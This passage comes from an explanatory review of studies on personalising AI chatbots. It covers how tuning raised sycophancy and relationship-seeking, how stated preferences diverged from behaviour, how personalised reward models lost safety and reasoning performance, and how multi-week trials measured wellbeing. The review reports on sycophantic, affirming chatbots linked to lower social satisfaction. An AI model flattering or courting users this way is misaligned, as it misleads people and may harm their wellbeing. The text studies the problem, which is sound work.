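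| Trait | Difference in tuned models | Rating points per extra point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No clear relation | – |

The last column is the product of the two before it and gives a rough guide to how much each trait could have added to the tuned models' ratings. Specificity accounts for more than half of the total, so much of what tuning amplified was probably useful. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking together account for about 1.8 points, slightly more than the personalised model's entire advantage over the pooled one.

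These figures don't establish that the traits themselves raised the ratings. Users and models became more sycophantic in response to each other, so a pleasant conversation could have produced both a flattering model and a high rating. The comparison also groups personalised and pooled models together, so it doesn't show that learning from individuals made the flattery worse.

The experiment also could not show what such replies do to people over time. Sessions lasted less than an hour on average, and no participant followed a model's advice for a month and then reported the results. Kirk and colleagues say that the experiment does not address these later effects.

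Even within the session, people's stated preferences often differed from what their behaviour suggested. The researchers recorded which model each participant wrote to first after seeing the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each. These measures matched the participant's stated favourite in only about 30% to 39% of cases. With four models, unrelated measures would agree about 25% of the time. By contrast, ratings and hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription agreed in 72.3% of cases.

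The low agreement does not show which measure to trust. A user may write a lot to a model because they enjoy the conversation or because the model keeps misunderstanding them. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a 14-day trial of a companion agent in which people used the agent about as often throughout but wrote less. Their opening messages shortened by about 3.4% a day, or roughly a third over the trial. If word count were taken as a measure of engagement, this could be read as a sign that the agent was getting worse, but the average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

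### Losses in safety and for minority users

Personalisation can also damage abilities that users' choices do not test. Dong and colleagues further trained a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, using individual users' choices. They tested the personalised models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model can pick the better of two replies. On two of the three datasets, the models became much better at predicting the user's choices, but their performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%.

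Both of those datasets have synthetic users. On the third, the Reddit summaries, safety and reasoning stayed about the same, but so did prediction accuracy. The experiment shows that learning a user's preferences can come with losses in safety and reasoning, but not how often this happens with real people. A developer who used such a reward model to train an assistant could make the assistant less safe. A pooled model given the same amount of further training would be a useful control, since training on new data can make a model worse at what it learned before.

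Some users can also gain more than others. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, whose accuracy differed by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed. The best method on average trains one reward model for everyone and, like P-DPO, combines user-specific and generic terms. It was up to 6% more accurate than training a separate model for each user.

The ranking was different for the user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model preserved this user's preferences, the method with the best average preserved them only partly, and the pooled model failed to capture them. This may be because the generic term draws predictions towards the majority. The result comes from only one such "user", which is itself a reward model, so it suggests a possible problem for minorities but doesn't estimate how they fare in general.

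### What longer trials have found

The longer trials mostly support the worry about sycophancy and relationship-seeking, but have found less evidence that personalisation itself causes harm. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that were more or less relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled how relationship-seeking each version was by adjusting the model's internal activity, which gave them finer control than written instructions.

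In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A first-day evaluation would therefore have correctly identified which versions people would find more engaging a month later, but greatly overstated the difference. Participants also felt about six points sadder when their conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, although they did not find those versions more helpful. Four weeks of use brought no discernible improvement in psychological or social health. Giving the chatbot access to a participant's earlier conversations had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it.

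*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. Some discussed personal problems with a chatbot that affirmed their views, and others with a neutral one. Participants found the affirming chatbot more helpful and felt that it understood them better. But its users were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. They did not spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but it favors the neutral chatbot, unlike the users' ratings.

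That chatbot forgot each conversation, so the trial tested sycophancy without personalisation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation more directly. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One version used summaries of earlier sessions, another used a long questionnaire that the participant had filled in beforehand, and a third had no personal information. Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not significantly affect how close they felt to the chatbot, how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it, or how much they regretted their decisions or sharing information.

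These results are reassuring about large effects over five days. The researchers planned for 380 people in each group to reliably detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, but ended up with about 330. They could easily have missed smaller effects, and effects that take months to develop would not have appeared.

One exploratory result shows why self-reports aren't enough. Participants whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions described their conversations as no more intimate than other participants did, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster from day to day than in the group without personalisation. People may therefore tell a system more about themselves without feeling more open.

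All three groups also came to see their chatbot as more competent and useful, which makes it hard to attribute improvement over time to personalisation. Participants in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as an assistant adapted over several sessions, but people may also come to like an assistant that doesn't adapt. A study needs a group, or a period for each user, in which the assistant stays the same.

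### Is it paternalistic to look beyond preferences?

A critic may object that adults can decide for themselves what kind of assistant they want. If people knowingly choose warmth over criticism, a developer who gives them criticism for their own good replaces their judgement with its own. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then choose which one they most wanted to keep talking to. The affirming one received 54.6% of the votes. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, which are good reasons to prefer it.

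The objection that overriding users' preferences is paternalistic is strongest when users know what they are choosing and only they bear the consequences. The 500 participants had tried each chatbot only briefly, so their choices do not show what they would think after three weeks. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, people asking for advice valued emotional support and validation more from those close to them than from an AI. They might still enjoy getting both from a chatbot without wanting it to take over that role. If a personalised system becomes more likely to help its user hurt someone else, refusing that help is not paternalism, because it protects the other person.

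A study can check whether people are well served without overruling their judgements, by asking them to judge again once they have had a chance to use the outputs. Some answers will change simply because people are inconsistent, as in the three-day retest. The researcher should therefore pick the outputs to revisit at random and check whether the changes mostly go against one model. If people move away from the personalised model's replies far more often than towards them, inconsistency alone is an unlikely explanation.

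Following users for several weeks can show whether the novelty wears off and whether their habits change. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research that suggests following users for at least four weeks, because changes may not be linear. But participants dropped out of even the five-day pilot in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025). Those who leave may be the ones the system suits least, so researchers should report how many left and ask them why.

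Letting users see and change what the system has learned about them partly answers the charge of paternalism, because they can decide which preferences it should follow. In *PRISM-X*, participants found personalisation based on their own judgements and statements more acceptable than personalisation inferred without their input (74.2 compared with 52.5 out of 100). Akbulut and colleagues recommend letting people easily find and remove personal information they have shared. But a user who leaves a profile unchanged may not have read it carefully. To check this, a researcher could add a statement from another user's profile, see whether the person removes it, and explain the deception afterwards.

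Researchers need to measure harm separately, because satisfaction ratings can rise while a user is being misled. They can give every user's model the same safety and factual questions before and after personalisation, at little cost and without using the user's time. This would reveal a large drop in safety or accuracy in a single user's model. Detecting small effects on people's lives requires much larger trials. A simple comparison with 80% power would need about 390 people in each group to detect a difference as small as the one in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found.
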